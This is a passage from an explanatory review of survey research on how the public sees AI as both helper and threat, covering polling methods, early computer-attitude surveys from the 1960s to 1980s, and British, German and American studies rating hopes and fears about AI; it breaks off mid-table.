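# How the public sees artificial intelligence as both threat and helper: the survey evidence

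## What is a public image of AI, and how does a survey measure it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people usually associate with human thinking, such as recognising a face, recommending a film or holding a conversation. Pollsters, academics and governments regularly ask the public what it expects from these systems. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on a database of 1,872 survey questions from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023, and more studies have appeared since. In many countries, large shares of people expect AI to help them and large shares expect it to harm them.

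An image of AI is a picture of what AI is or will do to people, such as a program that spots a tumour the doctor missed or a robot that refuses to be switched off. People get these images from films, news and conversation, and increasingly from using AI tools themselves. In 2019, Cave and Dihal, two scholars of stories about intelligent machines, reviewed fictional and non-fictional writing on AI and found four main hopes (immortality, ease, gratification, dominance) and four main fears (dehumanisation, obsolescence, uprising, displacement). To find out how many people share an image, a survey researcher must first describe it in a statement or short scenario, then record how people respond.

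Researchers occasionally ask open questions, which respondents answer in their own words. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, the programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Some 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, and 4% gave a negative opinion of AI instead of naming a technology. Open questions show what people think of unprompted, but researchers must then sort thousands of answers into categories, and an answer such as "chatbot" doesn't show whether the person expects AI to do good or harm. Most of the evidence therefore comes from closed questions, where the researcher writes both the image and the possible answers.

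### Knowledge, attitude and use

Knowing about AI is different from having an image of it. In the same American survey, 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 48% a lot. But people who have heard of AI may not recognise it. When Zhang and Dafoe surveyed US adults in 2018, only 28% correctly classified the recommendations on Netflix or Amazon as AI. Somebody can have a vivid image of a rebellious machine without knowing that AI recommends the films they watch. Closed questions tend to hide this lack of knowledge because few include an "I don't know" option. Dreksler and colleagues found one in just 11% of the questions in their database.

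A general attitude is an overall judgement of AI. Researchers measure it by asking whether people support or oppose the development of AI, whether it will be good or bad for society, or whether its benefits outweigh its risks. An image is more detailed and can include what in particular worries someone. Two people may both call themselves worried, one about a job at a call centre and the other about a system nobody can shut down, but researchers who ask only about worry in general will count them as the same. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, 2020) sorted the feelings of 10,005 people in eight countries under the four words of its title. "Futuristic" is closer to an image than "exciting" or "worrying", which are judgements, because a person can find AI futuristic without liking or disliking it.

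Whether people use AI is also distinct from what they think of it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49% of US adults use chatbots, while 16% expect AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years. At least a third of adults therefore use chatbots without expecting AI to benefit society. Horowitz and colleagues found a gap in the other direction, with people consistently less willing to use various autonomous AI applications themselves than to support policies allowing them.

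### Five images

Five images come up often enough to follow across countries and types of survey:

- Loss of control: AI systems act against human wishes in ways people can no longer stop. The robot uprising of the cinema is the most familiar version.
- Job destruction: AI takes over paid work and leaves fewer jobs for people. A typical question offers a choice between more jobs, fewer jobs and not much difference over the next 20 years.
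- Surveillance: governments, companies or employers use AI to watch people and draw conclusions about them. Pollsters often ask instead whether AI will make personal information less secure, which is a neighbouring worry. A thief who steals medical records and an employer who tracks every keystroke are different threats.
- Medical help: AI detects disease, advises patients or improves their treatment.
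- Companionship: AI keeps people company as a conversation partner, a friend or a source of comfort.

Four of the five appear together in a study by Nader and colleagues, who looked at whether people saw AI as a potential companion, an apocalyptic robot, a way to automate jobs or a tool of surveillance. Those who thought that films and television depict AI realistically leaned towards a friendly image, the companion, and a frightening one, the apocalyptic robot.

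Most people fear job destruction, surveillance and loss of control, while medical help is mostly a hope. Companionship is harder to classify as either. The German-language research behind *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) included one statement about AI as a conversation partner in elderly care and another about AI as a family member, and a person could easily welcome the first and object to the second.

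### Four ways of asking

In an agree-disagree item, respondents indicate how far they agree with a statement. The research company Ipsos, for example, uses one statement that products and services using AI make the respondent nervous, and another that these products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. Respondents answer each statement separately, so someone who is nervous about AI but also sees its benefits can agree with both. A known weakness of this format is acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says.

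A forced-choice question doesn't let people say that they agree with both answers. The World Risk Poll, which surveys about 150,000 people around the world every two years, asks whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Anyone who expects plenty of both must pick one or give no opinion. In North America, the share choosing "help" fell from 41% in 2019 to 33% in 2021, and the share choosing "harm" fell from 47% to 34%. The share choosing neither rose from 12% to 33%, as more people said they had no opinion.

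Other pollsters offer a middle option between the two opposed answers. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. It varies the order of the first two answers between respondents and always puts the middle one last. In June 2026, 9% were more excited, 52% more concerned and 37% equally both. Leaving out the middle group can badly distort a result. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43%, the largest group, thought risks and benefits equal. Without that group, the result shows only that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one.

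The answer "equally concerned and excited" is harder to interpret. Some people who choose it may be ambivalent, holding strong positive and strong negative evaluations of AI at the same time. Others may be indifferent and choose it because it is the closest option to having no strong view.

Finally, researchers can describe a scenario and have people rate it on a scale. In the survey of the German-speaking public for *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), each participant rated 15 brief scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71. One scale ran from "will not happen" to "will happen" within the next ten years, and others covered risk, benefit and overall value. Likelihood and value need separate scales because people can expect something without approving of it. Participants rated misuse of AI by criminals, for example, among the most likely scenarios.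 Giving each participant a random selection lets the survey cover many images without exhausting anyone, but only about 4% of participants rate any particular pair. Few people's reactions to, say, a medical scenario and a surveillance scenario can therefore be compared.

### From answers to percentages

Newspapers usually report the percentage of all respondents who gave one answer to one question, such as Pew's 52% who were "more concerned than excited" about AI. How well such a figure represents a country depends first on how the pollster found the respondents.

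In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random, so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* explains how this works for a standing group of roughly 10,000 US adults. The centre draws random addresses from the Postal Service's list of homes and invites the adult in each household who has the next birthday, so nobody can volunteer. Random selection doesn't determine who accepts, however, and most people who are invited never answer. For a survey in March 2026, 87% of the panel members whom the centre approached took part, but Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives a cumulative response rate of 3% after counting everyone who declined to join or later dropped out.

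An opt-in panel consists of people who signed themselves up to take online surveys, often after seeing an advertisement or an offer of rewards. These panels are cheaper than probability-based panels and very common, but less accurate. In 2021, researchers gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults in three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples, then compared the results with 28 reliable figures from official sources on matters such as voting and health. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples, according to Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. The test included no questions about AI, for which no official figure exists, but there is little reason to think that the problem affects only factual questions. Much of the research on public opinion of AI carries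 this risk. Among 112 studies whose sampling method Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used a probability sample, and 43% recruited people online with no attempt to match the population.

Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the answers. If women make up 51% of a country but 60% of the respondents, the pollster counts each woman's answer as 0.85 and each man's as slightly more than 1.2. Similar adjustments for age, education and other traits make the sample match the census. Weighting works only for traits the pollster has measured, and even then imperfectly. After weighting, all three probability-based panels in the 2021 test still overstated turnout at the previous year's presidential election by 8 or 9 points, because politically active people are more willing to join panels.

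The margin of error describes how far a result may differ from the true figure because of who happened to be sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*). With 1,000 people, the margin is about plus or minus 3 percentage points, so a result of 50% is compatible with anything from 47% to 53% in the population. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, meaning that if the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. Pew Research Center reports a margin of 1.8 points for its 3,488 respondents in June 2026. Subgroups have larger margins than the full sample, about 6 points for 250 young people within a sample of 1,000. The margin of error doesn't cover errors caused by question wording or by certain kinds of people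 refusing to take part.

### Who asks

Most of the relevant recurring surveys come from three sources. Ipsos, a commercial market research company, puts the same agree-disagree items about AI to people in some 30 countries. Eurobarometer, the European Commission's long-running series of opinion surveys in EU member states, has covered robots and AI in several rounds. Pew Research Center, a non-profit research organisation in Washington, repeats its questions on its American panel and has also surveyed 25 countries. Gallup, the American polling company, has joined them on a larger scale. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe its work in more than 140 countries during 2026 and the difficulty of writing questions that are clear to people who have rarely encountered AI but still useful in countries where nearly everyone has.

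### Two camps or one crowd

Suppose that half of a country agrees that AI will make life better and half agrees that AI is dangerous. We can't tell from these percentages whether the same people hold both views. The hopeful and the fearful could be two separate groups. Or half the country could have mixed feelings and agree with both statements, while the other half is indifferent and agrees with neither. The percentages would be the same in both cases.

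Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly report on AI, reports that in 2025, 59% of respondents worldwide thought that AI products offer more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said that such products make them nervous. These figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. This overlap could be as high as 52%, if everyone who was nervous also saw more benefits than drawbacks. The hopeful and the fearful could therefore be largely different people, or all the fearful could also be hopeful. To find the true overlap, a researcher has to count the people who agreed with both statements in the individual questionnaires.

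## Did people see computers as both helper and threat before modern AI?

Americans answered survey questions about computers as helpers and threats as early as 1963. Robert S. Lee published the results in 1970 as *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. The 1963 date comes from *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987). Computers were then large machines in laboratories, government offices and big companies, and nobody had one at home.

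Lee asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with statements about "electronic brain machines". *A study of attitudes about computers among faculty of three community colleges* (Agnir, 1989) reprints 17 of these statements. Several describe a useful machine that speeds up scientific progress, frees people for more interesting work and gives the average person a better life. Others describe a machine that thinks as human beings do, makes important decisions better than they can and may someday be "running our lives for us". The questionnaire therefore already covered loss of control. It also covered job loss, in a statement that the machines help to create unemployment. None of the 17 statements mentions surveillance, medicine or companionship.

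### Two views that one person could hold

Lee used factor analysis to find out which answers went together. The method starts with the correlation between every pair of statements, a number between −1 and +1. A negative correlation means that people who agree with one statement tend to reject the other, and zero means that the answers have no linear connection. The next step is to find a few underlying factors that could account for all these correlations. Each statement has a loading on each factor, which shows how closely the answers to that statement follow the factor.

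Lee found two factors in people's responses to statements about computers. One was a view of the computer as a "beneficial tool", and the other was a view of it as an "awesome thinking machine" that acts more or less on its own. If hope and fear were opposites, one factor would explain most of the pattern, with positive loadings for the hopeful statements and negative loadings for the fearful ones. Noble and O'Connor, in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, describe Lee's two views as independent, so knowing how useful a person thought computers were would not help predict how far that person saw them as thinking machines.

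Suppose that half the population scores above average on seeing computers as a helper, and half scores above average on seeing them as a threat. If the two views are independent, a quarter of people score above average on both and a quarter score below average on both. Both groups might choose a middle option between the two views, which would hide the difference between them. In 1994, Brock and Sulsky's *Attitudes Toward Computers* tested the two factors again and presented them as the usual account of what people think about computers. Some modern scales for AI also score positive and negative attitudes separately.

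However, someone awed by a thinking machine in 1963 may have been frightened, delighted or a bit of both. In 1984, Noble and O'Connor put some of Lee's statements to 271 people using the new computer catalogue at an Australian university library. Like Lee, they found two factors, which they called distrust and positive acceptance. The statement that computers are so amazing that they stagger the imagination fell mainly under acceptance, alongside the expectation of a better life for the average person. Distrust centred on the ideas that computers have minds of their own and act as if they always know best.

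Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, can also make hope and fear look more independent than they are. A person's answer to a hopeful statement can be written as *h* + *a* and the answer to a fearful one as *f* + *a*, where *h* and *f* are real opinions and *a* is acquiescence. If *a* is unrelated to the opinions, the covariance between the two answers (the quantity from which a correlation is calculated) is cov(*h*, *f*) + var(*a*). The second term is positive whenever people differ in their readiness to agree, so it can cancel out a real opposition between hope and fear. Some people do answer this way. Noble and O'Connor discarded about a third of their questionnaires because people had left them incomplete or given the same answer over and over.

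### How many people agreed with both?

Factor analysis shows which answers vary together but doesn't show how many people agree with them. The best early evidence of how many agreed is the Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), a study for the Canadian government that interviewed 1,030 people across the country in June 1971. Only 13% reported any direct contact with a computer, although 72% had received something at home that a computer had printed, most often a bill.

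Some 86% agreed that computers are important in scientific research, 58% that they will improve education and 47% that they will raise the standard of living. But about 70% thought that computers will cause unemployment, 62% that they make individuals feel like numbers, and 28% that they will take over people's personal lives. More than half also thought it likely that personal information stored on computers would reach the wrong people.

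Many Canadians held both images. Given the largest of these percentages, at least 56% must have agreed both that computers are important in science and that they will cause unemployment. But people can think computers are useful to scientists without being very hopeful about them. As few as 17% may have agreed with both the statement about a higher standard of living and the one about unemployment.

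The Social Survey Research Centre went further and concluded that the overwhelming majority "live with two sets of conflicting attitudes". It said people accepted intellectually that computers benefited society but feared the consequences for themselves and their relationships. It based this partly on small group discussions in Toronto and Montreal, where some women worried that a home computer would come between them and their families. The national figures fit the claim about personal fears less well. Although 50% expected computers to change the lives of children at the time greatly or entirely, 84% expected them to change their own lives only somewhat or not at all.

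Americans gave similarly mixed answers in a 1971 national poll by *Time* magazine and the American Federation of Information Processing Societies. Of those polled, 54% agreed that computers dehumanise people by treating everyone as a number. An even larger share believed that computers would improve life, according to Reese and colleagues. At least 8% of respondents must have held both views.

Four years later *Creative Computing*, an American magazine for computer hobbyists and teachers, ran its own survey. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) covers 300 adults and 543 young people in the United States and Germany. The table shows the percentages who strongly or mostly agreed with six of the survey's 17 statements.

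| Statement | Adults | Young people |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will improve education | 87% | 84% |
| Computers will improve health care | 79% | 54% |
| Computers will create as many jobs as they eliminate | 63% | 40% |
| Computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number | 37% | 40% |
| Computers isolate the people who use them | 19% | 21% |
| A person today cannot escape the influence of computers | 92% | 67% |

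At least 24% of each age group must have agreed both that computers will improve education and that they dehumanise society. The young were less optimistic than adults about health care and jobs, but hardly more likely to agree that computers dehumanise or isolate people, although the magazine described them as more threatened. The bigger difference was that 50% of adults rejected the statement about dehumanisation, compared with 31% of the young. Many young people instead chose "neutral or no opinion", so their lack of optimism was often closer to indifference than to fear.

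These percentages describe the people who filled in the questionnaire, not the American or German public. About a third had training or experience in computing. *Creative Computing* also offered it as a classroom exercise, in which each student filled in one copy and used another to interview an adult. The share of young people in the sample is uncertain, because the magazine gives it as 36% in its description and 64% in its table of results.

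Creative Computing nevertheless compared the adults in its survey with those in the 1971 poll. Agreement with the statement on dehumanisation had dropped from 54% to 37%, which the magazine called "a rather positive shift in attitude". The samples were so different that the drop may reflect who answered rather than a change in attitudes.

### Did the fears grow?

Perry Morrison's Australian survey, which reused Lee's questionnaire, seemed to show the opposite trend. Morrison published the results in *Communications of the ACM* in December 1983. Respondents worried that computers would put people out of work, dehumanise them and gain power over their lives, and they doubted the machines' reliability. According to Agnir, Morrison saw signs of a shift towards negative attitudes and wondered whether it extended beyond Australia.

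Morrison's main evidence was the order of the factors. In Lee's analysis, the "beneficial tool" view explained the most variance, meaning the largest share of the differences between people's answers. In Morrison's, a factor made up of the fears did. The share of variance a factor explains doesn't measure how many people agree with it, so this difference doesn't show that the population had become mostly fearful. Researchers calculate the share by squaring the factor's loadings, adding them up and dividing by the number of statements. In the library survey, Noble and O'Connor got a sum of 2.678 across 15 statements for distrust, or 17.9%, against 13.9% for positive acceptance.

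A fear factor can therefore come first because the questionnaire contains more fearful statements, or because people's answers to those statements are more closely correlated. If everybody feared computers equally, there would be no fear factor, since there would be no differences in fear to explain.

Other surveys from the period don't show fear rising steadily in rank either. In the Canadian data of 1971, a factor that the Social Survey Research Centre named "Depersonalization/Loss of Control" already came first, explaining 17.4% of the variance, while technological benefits came second with 9.7%. The fear factor drew on nine questions and the benefits factor on four. The fear factor was also broader than loss of control alone, because it included unemployment, family life and the feeling of being a number. In a survey of Baltimore accountants, lawyers, pharmacists and physicians that Zoltan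 and Chapanis published in 1982, however, the largest factor closely resembled Lee's "beneficial tool", as Noble and O'Connor report, and dehumanisation came second.

Morrison surveyed students at the University of New England in Australia, while Lee had surveyed the general American public some twenty years earlier. The students may well have been more worried, but the difference could come from their age, education or country as easily as from the passing of time.

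People at the same university could distrust computers in general and still like the one they were using. In Noble and O'Connor's 1984 library survey there, 95.6% of respondents accepted the new catalogue, even though their distrust of computers varied widely. Everyone in the sample had chosen to use the catalogue and then to answer questions about it on the same terminal. This probably raised the approval rate, but it wouldn't explain why people with such different opinions of computers approved of the catalogue.

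In the same year, Reese and colleagues surveyed 1,076 Texans by telephone, using a better sample drawn from random numbers. They asked about new communication technologies, including computers and interactive cable television. About 58% agreed that the technologies would give them greater control over what they watched and read, and 52% agreed that the government would be able to use them to invade people's privacy. At least 10% must have agreed with both statements, so here too some people expected both more control over information and a risk of surveillance.

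The researchers also looked for a single scale from optimism to pessimism across five statements and found no strong one. Answers about whether ordinary people could afford the technologies and whether most of society would benefit had a correlation of 0.54, but the next highest correlation between any two statements was only 0.20. So a Texan's opinion on one issue was a poor guide to their opinion on most of the others.

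### From computers to AI

By 2016, pollsters were asking about AI by name. In a British Science Association poll that year, 60% of respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs within ten years, and 36% saw it as a threat to the survival of humanity. ChatGPT appeared six years later, so both fears predate the current generation of chatbots. The two figures total only 96%, so they don't prove that anyone held both fears, and neither measures hope. A later British survey asked each respondent about four hopes and four fears.

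The drop from the 70% of Canadians who expected unemployment in 1971 to the British 60% is weak evidence of a decline, because the Canadians responded to a statement about computers that set no date, and the British to one about AI and the next ten years. The comparison is even weaker for loss of control, because a computer taking over someone's personal life, which 28% of Canadians expected, is a much smaller disaster than the end of humanity.

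The older surveys show that large numbers of people saw computers as both useful and dangerous decades before they could talk to one, so today's mixed feelings are unlikely to be only a reaction to chatbots. The surveys don't show whether the level of fear has stayed the same, or whether individuals kept their opinions as the machines changed, because none of the researchers questioned the same people again years later.

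Even repeating a statement word for word doesn't solve the problem. Noble and O'Connor still asked about "electronic brain machines" in 1984. To Lee's respondents, the phrase meant a distant machine that few of them had ever seen, but the library users read it on the screen of a computer they had just used to look for a book.

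## Which images attract and which repel when people rate many at once?

Researchers have studied which images of AI attract and which repel by asking people to rate eight images in a British survey, 71 in a German one and 40 in an American one. The British list came from the hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal found in writing about intelligent machines.

### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

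In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal sort the ideas in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into four pairs:

- Immortality and inhumanity: people hope that AI will help them live much longer, for example through new drugs and personalised medicine. But someone who keeps enhancing their body may become more machine than human and lose their identity.
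- Ease and obsolescence: people hope that machines will do the work they don't want to do. A machine that can do all of somebody's work can also put them out of a job.
- Gratification and alienation: AI could entertain people and satisfy their desires. If it does this better than other human beings can, people may stop needing one another.
- Dominance and uprising: AI could give its owners powerful weapons and defences, which might then turn against them.

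Cave and Dihal argue that the conditions needed to fulfil each hope also make the corresponding fear possible, and that the difference between them depends on control. In a lecture, Dihal explains that people may lose that control because machines would need humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and the same qualities would let them refuse to. This explains the fear of uprising better than the fear of obsolescence, because an office worker can lose a job to software that does exactly what the employer wants.

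### Eight images in Britain

The pairs describe what stories have in common, and readers of those stories may not notice the fear that each hope contains. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), therefore wrote one statement for each hope and fear and put them to an online panel in the UK. They weighted the answers of 1,078 respondents to match the population. Only the 85% who had heard of AI, about 900 people, continued to the main questions.

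These people saw all eight statements in random order, without labels such as "hope" or "fear". They said which ones they had come across before, then rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited. They measured likelihood on a similar scale. The table leaves out everyone who gave a score from 4 to 7.

| Image | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
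|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Transform medicine so that we could live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | Make us over-reliant and replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
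| Gratification | Become the perfect friend, who always listens and meets every desire | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | Satisfy us so well that we prefer it to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance | Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising | Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Only ease and immortality drew more excitement than concern. Immortality's 4-point lead could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The immortality statement is also a poor measure of how people feel about medical help, because it combines better medicine with living forever, and a person could want the first and dread the second.

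The researchers wrote the perfect friend as a wholly positive image, but it did worse than they expected. They suggest that respondents saw a threat behind it, and some people wrote elsewhere in the survey that they worried about machines replacing humans. But respondents didn't have to explain their scores, and they may simply have found a friend who is "ready to meet our every desire" unpleasant.

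Smarter weapons drew twice as much concern as excitement. The statement was about "our" military, but respondents may not have thought of the military as theirs. About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one respondent asked, "Who is going to ask me?"

Obsolescence and alienation tied for the highest level of concern, but the obsolescence statement combined jobs, relationships and socialising. Cave and colleagues had meant it to be mainly about work and acknowledge that combining them was an oversight. The 51% therefore doesn't measure how many people feared for jobs.

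The paper also gives an average score for each statement, but these averages are hard to reconcile with the percentages, which are the safer guide. The reported average for immortality is 7. Even if everyone in the concerned group had given the highest score it allows, a 3, everyone in the middle group a 7, and everyone in the excited group a 10, the average would be only 6.9. With more typical scores within each group, it would be about 5.6.

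#### Did people see the fear in the hope?

Cave and colleagues conclude that many people recognise one underlying scenario in the two statements of a pair and respond "according to their predispositions, regardless of how it is framed". They point out that people had heard of the two statements about equally often, and that even the hopes caused concern.

The figures give this only limited support. Ease and obsolescence both describe machines taking over human tasks, but 13% were concerned about ease and 51% about obsolescence, which suggests that framing made a difference. Part of that gap may come from the mention of relationships, but concern about the fear was also 11 to 21 points higher than concern about the hope in the other three pairs.

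Similar recognition isn't strong evidence of a link between hope and fear either. Recognition of immortality differed by 1 point from that of alienation, but by 6 points from that of inhumanity, the fear it is paired with. The four least familiar statements all describe extremes, such as living forever or a perfect friend, and few people thought any of them likely. Their extremeness alone could explain the similar figures.

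By the researchers' own count, none of the hopes in the survey worried more than 34% of people, yet the paper concludes that in some parts of the world a majority see downsides even in hopeful images. Depending on the statement, between 41% and 59% of people gave a middling score. Some of them may have been ambivalent and others indifferent.

The eight images come from English-language Western writing, and Cave and colleagues warn against applying their results elsewhere. They suggest testing the perfect friend image in Japan and South Korea, where people seem much more positive about having AI as a friend. Later studies abroad are only partly comparable. Sartori and Bocca, in *Minding the gap(s)*, examined emotional responses to hopeful and fearful stories in Italy, but they collected their data within the University of Bologna, so the results can't be generalized to the Italian public.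 Kelley and colleagues covered eight countries but asked different questions.

### Seventy-one scenarios in Germany

None of the British statements is about surveillance, and the only one about medicine is a promise of eternal life. Philipp Brauner and four colleagues at RWTH Aachen University covered far more images in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* by giving each participant 15 of the 71 scenarios. They recruited 1,354 people from an online panel to match the German population on traits such as age, gender and education. They kept 1,100 after removing those who didn't finish, failed an attention check or rushed.

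Each scenario completed the phrase "In 10 years, AI...", and participants judged its risk to them personally. The researchers converted the six-point ratings of likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value to a scale from −100 to +100. An overall value of +100 would mean that everyone gave the scenario the most positive rating. The table lists 17 of the scenarios, slightly reworded and ordered by overall value.

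| Scenario | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves our health | +20 | +5 | +31 | +24 |
| AI is a conversation partner in elderly care | +34 | −6 | +26 | +18 |
| AI helps me with my tasks | +39 | +2 | +29 | +18 |
| AI carries out medical diagnoses | +47 | +21 | +32 | +16 |
| AI drives cars independently | +69 | +36 | +22 | +4 |
| AI decides on medical treatments | +30 | +46 | +6 | −15 |
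| AI supervises our behaviour in public | +55 | +46 | +4 | −22 |
| AI is more intelligent than humans | +18 | +49 | +5 | −22 |
| AI is a family member | −43 | +29 | −24 | −32 |
| AI destroys many jobs | +46 | +49 | −14 | −34 |
| AI destroys humanity | −20 | +42 | −29 | −43 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | +18 | +57 | −24 | −46 |
| AI reduces our need for relationships | 0 | +45 | −37 | −49 |
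| AI determines warfare | +24 | +66 | −23 | −51 |
| AI supervises our private life | +56 | +67 | −28 | −51 |
| AI decides about our death | −33 | +51 | −43 | −51 |
| Criminals misuse AI | +68 | +68 | −27 | −66 |

Across all 71 scenarios, the average value was −20, and only 16 scenarios scored above zero. The average depends on how many unpleasant scenarios the researchers chose to include, so it doesn't show that Germans dislike most of what AI does. Academic AI experts rated the same scenarios −4 on average.

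About 232 people rated each scenario. Their ratings varied widely, so each average has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way, before allowing for the weaknesses of an online panel. The order of the top few scenarios is therefore uncertain, but the gap between better health and criminal misuse is far too large to be chance.

Small changes in a scenario could change people's ratings a lot. People liked the idea of AI diagnosing disease, disliked the idea of it choosing the treatment, and strongly disliked the idea of it deciding about their death. They rated an AI that humans can't control about twice as negatively as one that is merely more intelligent than humans. They disliked surveillance in private life much more than surveillance in public. When asked what the main aim of AI regulation should be, 45% chose human control and supervision, while 13% chose transparency.

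People may welcome AI even when it does more than assist them. Participants rated self-driving cars slightly positively, even though these cars make decisions on which lives depend. They may have judged the convenience worth the risk, or they may have been used to the idea, since they thought no other scenario was more likely.

Ratings of AI companionship also varied with the details of the scenario. A conversation partner in elderly care was one of the most popular scenarios, while an AI family member scored 50 points lower. This is further evidence that a researcher's wording affects how people react.

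The least believable result is the one for the end of humanity. Eleven scenarios scored lower, including AI making political decisions, and participants saw less personal risk in human extinction than in AI administering justice. Few people can really think that AI in the courts is more dangerous than extinction. Some may have rated extinction mildly because they didn't take it seriously, although the question asked how they would judge it if it came true. The ratings are quick reactions, and a difference between two scenarios doesn't always reflect how bad people would consider the outcomes.

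#### How risk and benefit add up

The researchers used regression to see how well a scenario's risk and benefit predict its overall value. This method finds the weights that bring a formula as close as possible to the actual ratings. Without one small term that made no significant difference, the formula is:

value ≈ 1.2 − 0.490 × risk + 0.672 × benefit

The formula gives a value of −31.8 for AI destroying many jobs, which has a risk of 48.7 and a benefit of −13.6; the actual value was −33.5. Across scenarios, 10 extra points of benefit go with a value almost 7 points higher, and 10 extra points of risk with a value about 5 points lower. The full model accounts for 96.5% of the differences in average value between scenarios. The paper's abstract gives slightly different weights, −0.504 for risk and +0.710 for benefit.

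Participants' ratings of likelihood and value were almost uncorrelated (0.05). For example, they thought self-driving cars and criminal misuse were about equally likely but felt very differently about them.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, used the same German data to compare people instead of scenarios. They averaged each person's ratings and modeled how positive people felt about AI based on the risk and benefit they saw in it. Benefit (weight +0.703) counted almost twice as much as risk (−0.361), and the model accounted for 82% of the differences between people.

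Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, quotes Brauner as saying that stressing tangible benefits may do more for acceptance than trying to reduce risks. The regression doesn't establish this, because nobody's view of the risks or benefits changed during the survey. People may also call a scenario useless and risky because they already dislike it, which would help explain why the regression fits so well.

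People who saw more risk in their scenarios also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. This does not necessarily contradict Lee's finding from 1963 that hopeful and fearful views of computers were independent, because Lee's respondents reacted to separate hopeful and fearful statements, while the Germans judged the risk and benefit of the same scenario. A person could be enthusiastic about medical AI and frightened of AI in war without rating either as both useful and risky.

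Brauner told Dolan that he didn't know whether the negative ratings came from the choice of topics or from a German anxiety. A small comparison of German and Chinese students found that the two groups differed in their ratings and in how they weighed risk against benefit, but neither group was representative of its country.

### Forty statements in the United States

In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to choose between images instead of rating them one by one. Their 330 participants came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning.

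Participants first described their own hopes and fears, then read the views of at least five people from *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Finally, they imagined themselves ten years in the future and looked at ten random pairs of statements. For each pair, they chose the goal they wished "we" had spent money on. The 40 statements, half hopes and half fears, came from interviews with people on the *Time* list.

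The researchers ranked the statements by how often participants chose each one, adjusting for the statements it was compared with. Making sure that AI upholds human rights came first, followed by using it for scientific breakthroughs and not letting it operate without human oversight. Preventing AI from destroying humanity came sixth, and making people more productive seventh. Participants cared least about protecting AI development from strict regulation.

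A high rank means people wanted to spend money on something, which is different from finding it attractive or frightening. The "hope" and "fear" labels don't help much either, because setting "strict guardrails" for AI counts as a hope and avoiding AI without human oversight counts as a fear, although both would keep people in charge.

The exact order is also uncertain. Forty statements make 780 possible pairs, and 330 people made ten choices each, which gives an average of about four choices per pair. Wording may also have affected the ranking. Avoiding AI that can cause violence came fifth, but avoiding the use of AI to develop new pathogens came 34th, perhaps because some participants didn't know what a pathogen was.

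The answers participants wrote beforehand are better evidence of the images they already had in mind. Job losses came up 144 times and uncontrollable AI 49 times, although Moreira and colleagues emphasise the public's fear of AI getting out of control. The most common hope was for better medicine and other social services, with 74 mentions. Some people wrote down several fears, so these counts can't be read as percentages of participants.

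Participants also rated their overall hope and overall fear separately, from 0 to 10. The researchers subtracted fear from hope and reported an average difference of 0.8, which is slightly hopeful. The difference doesn't show whether people were ambivalent or indifferent, since a person who rated both at 9 and a person who rated both at 1 would each score zero.

### Where the three surveys agree

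The table sets the closest equivalents from the three countries side by side. The German figures are overall values, and the American ones show how often an image came up in people's own words.

| Image | Britain: excited / concerned | Germany: value | US: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday help | 29% / 13% | +18 | 65 |
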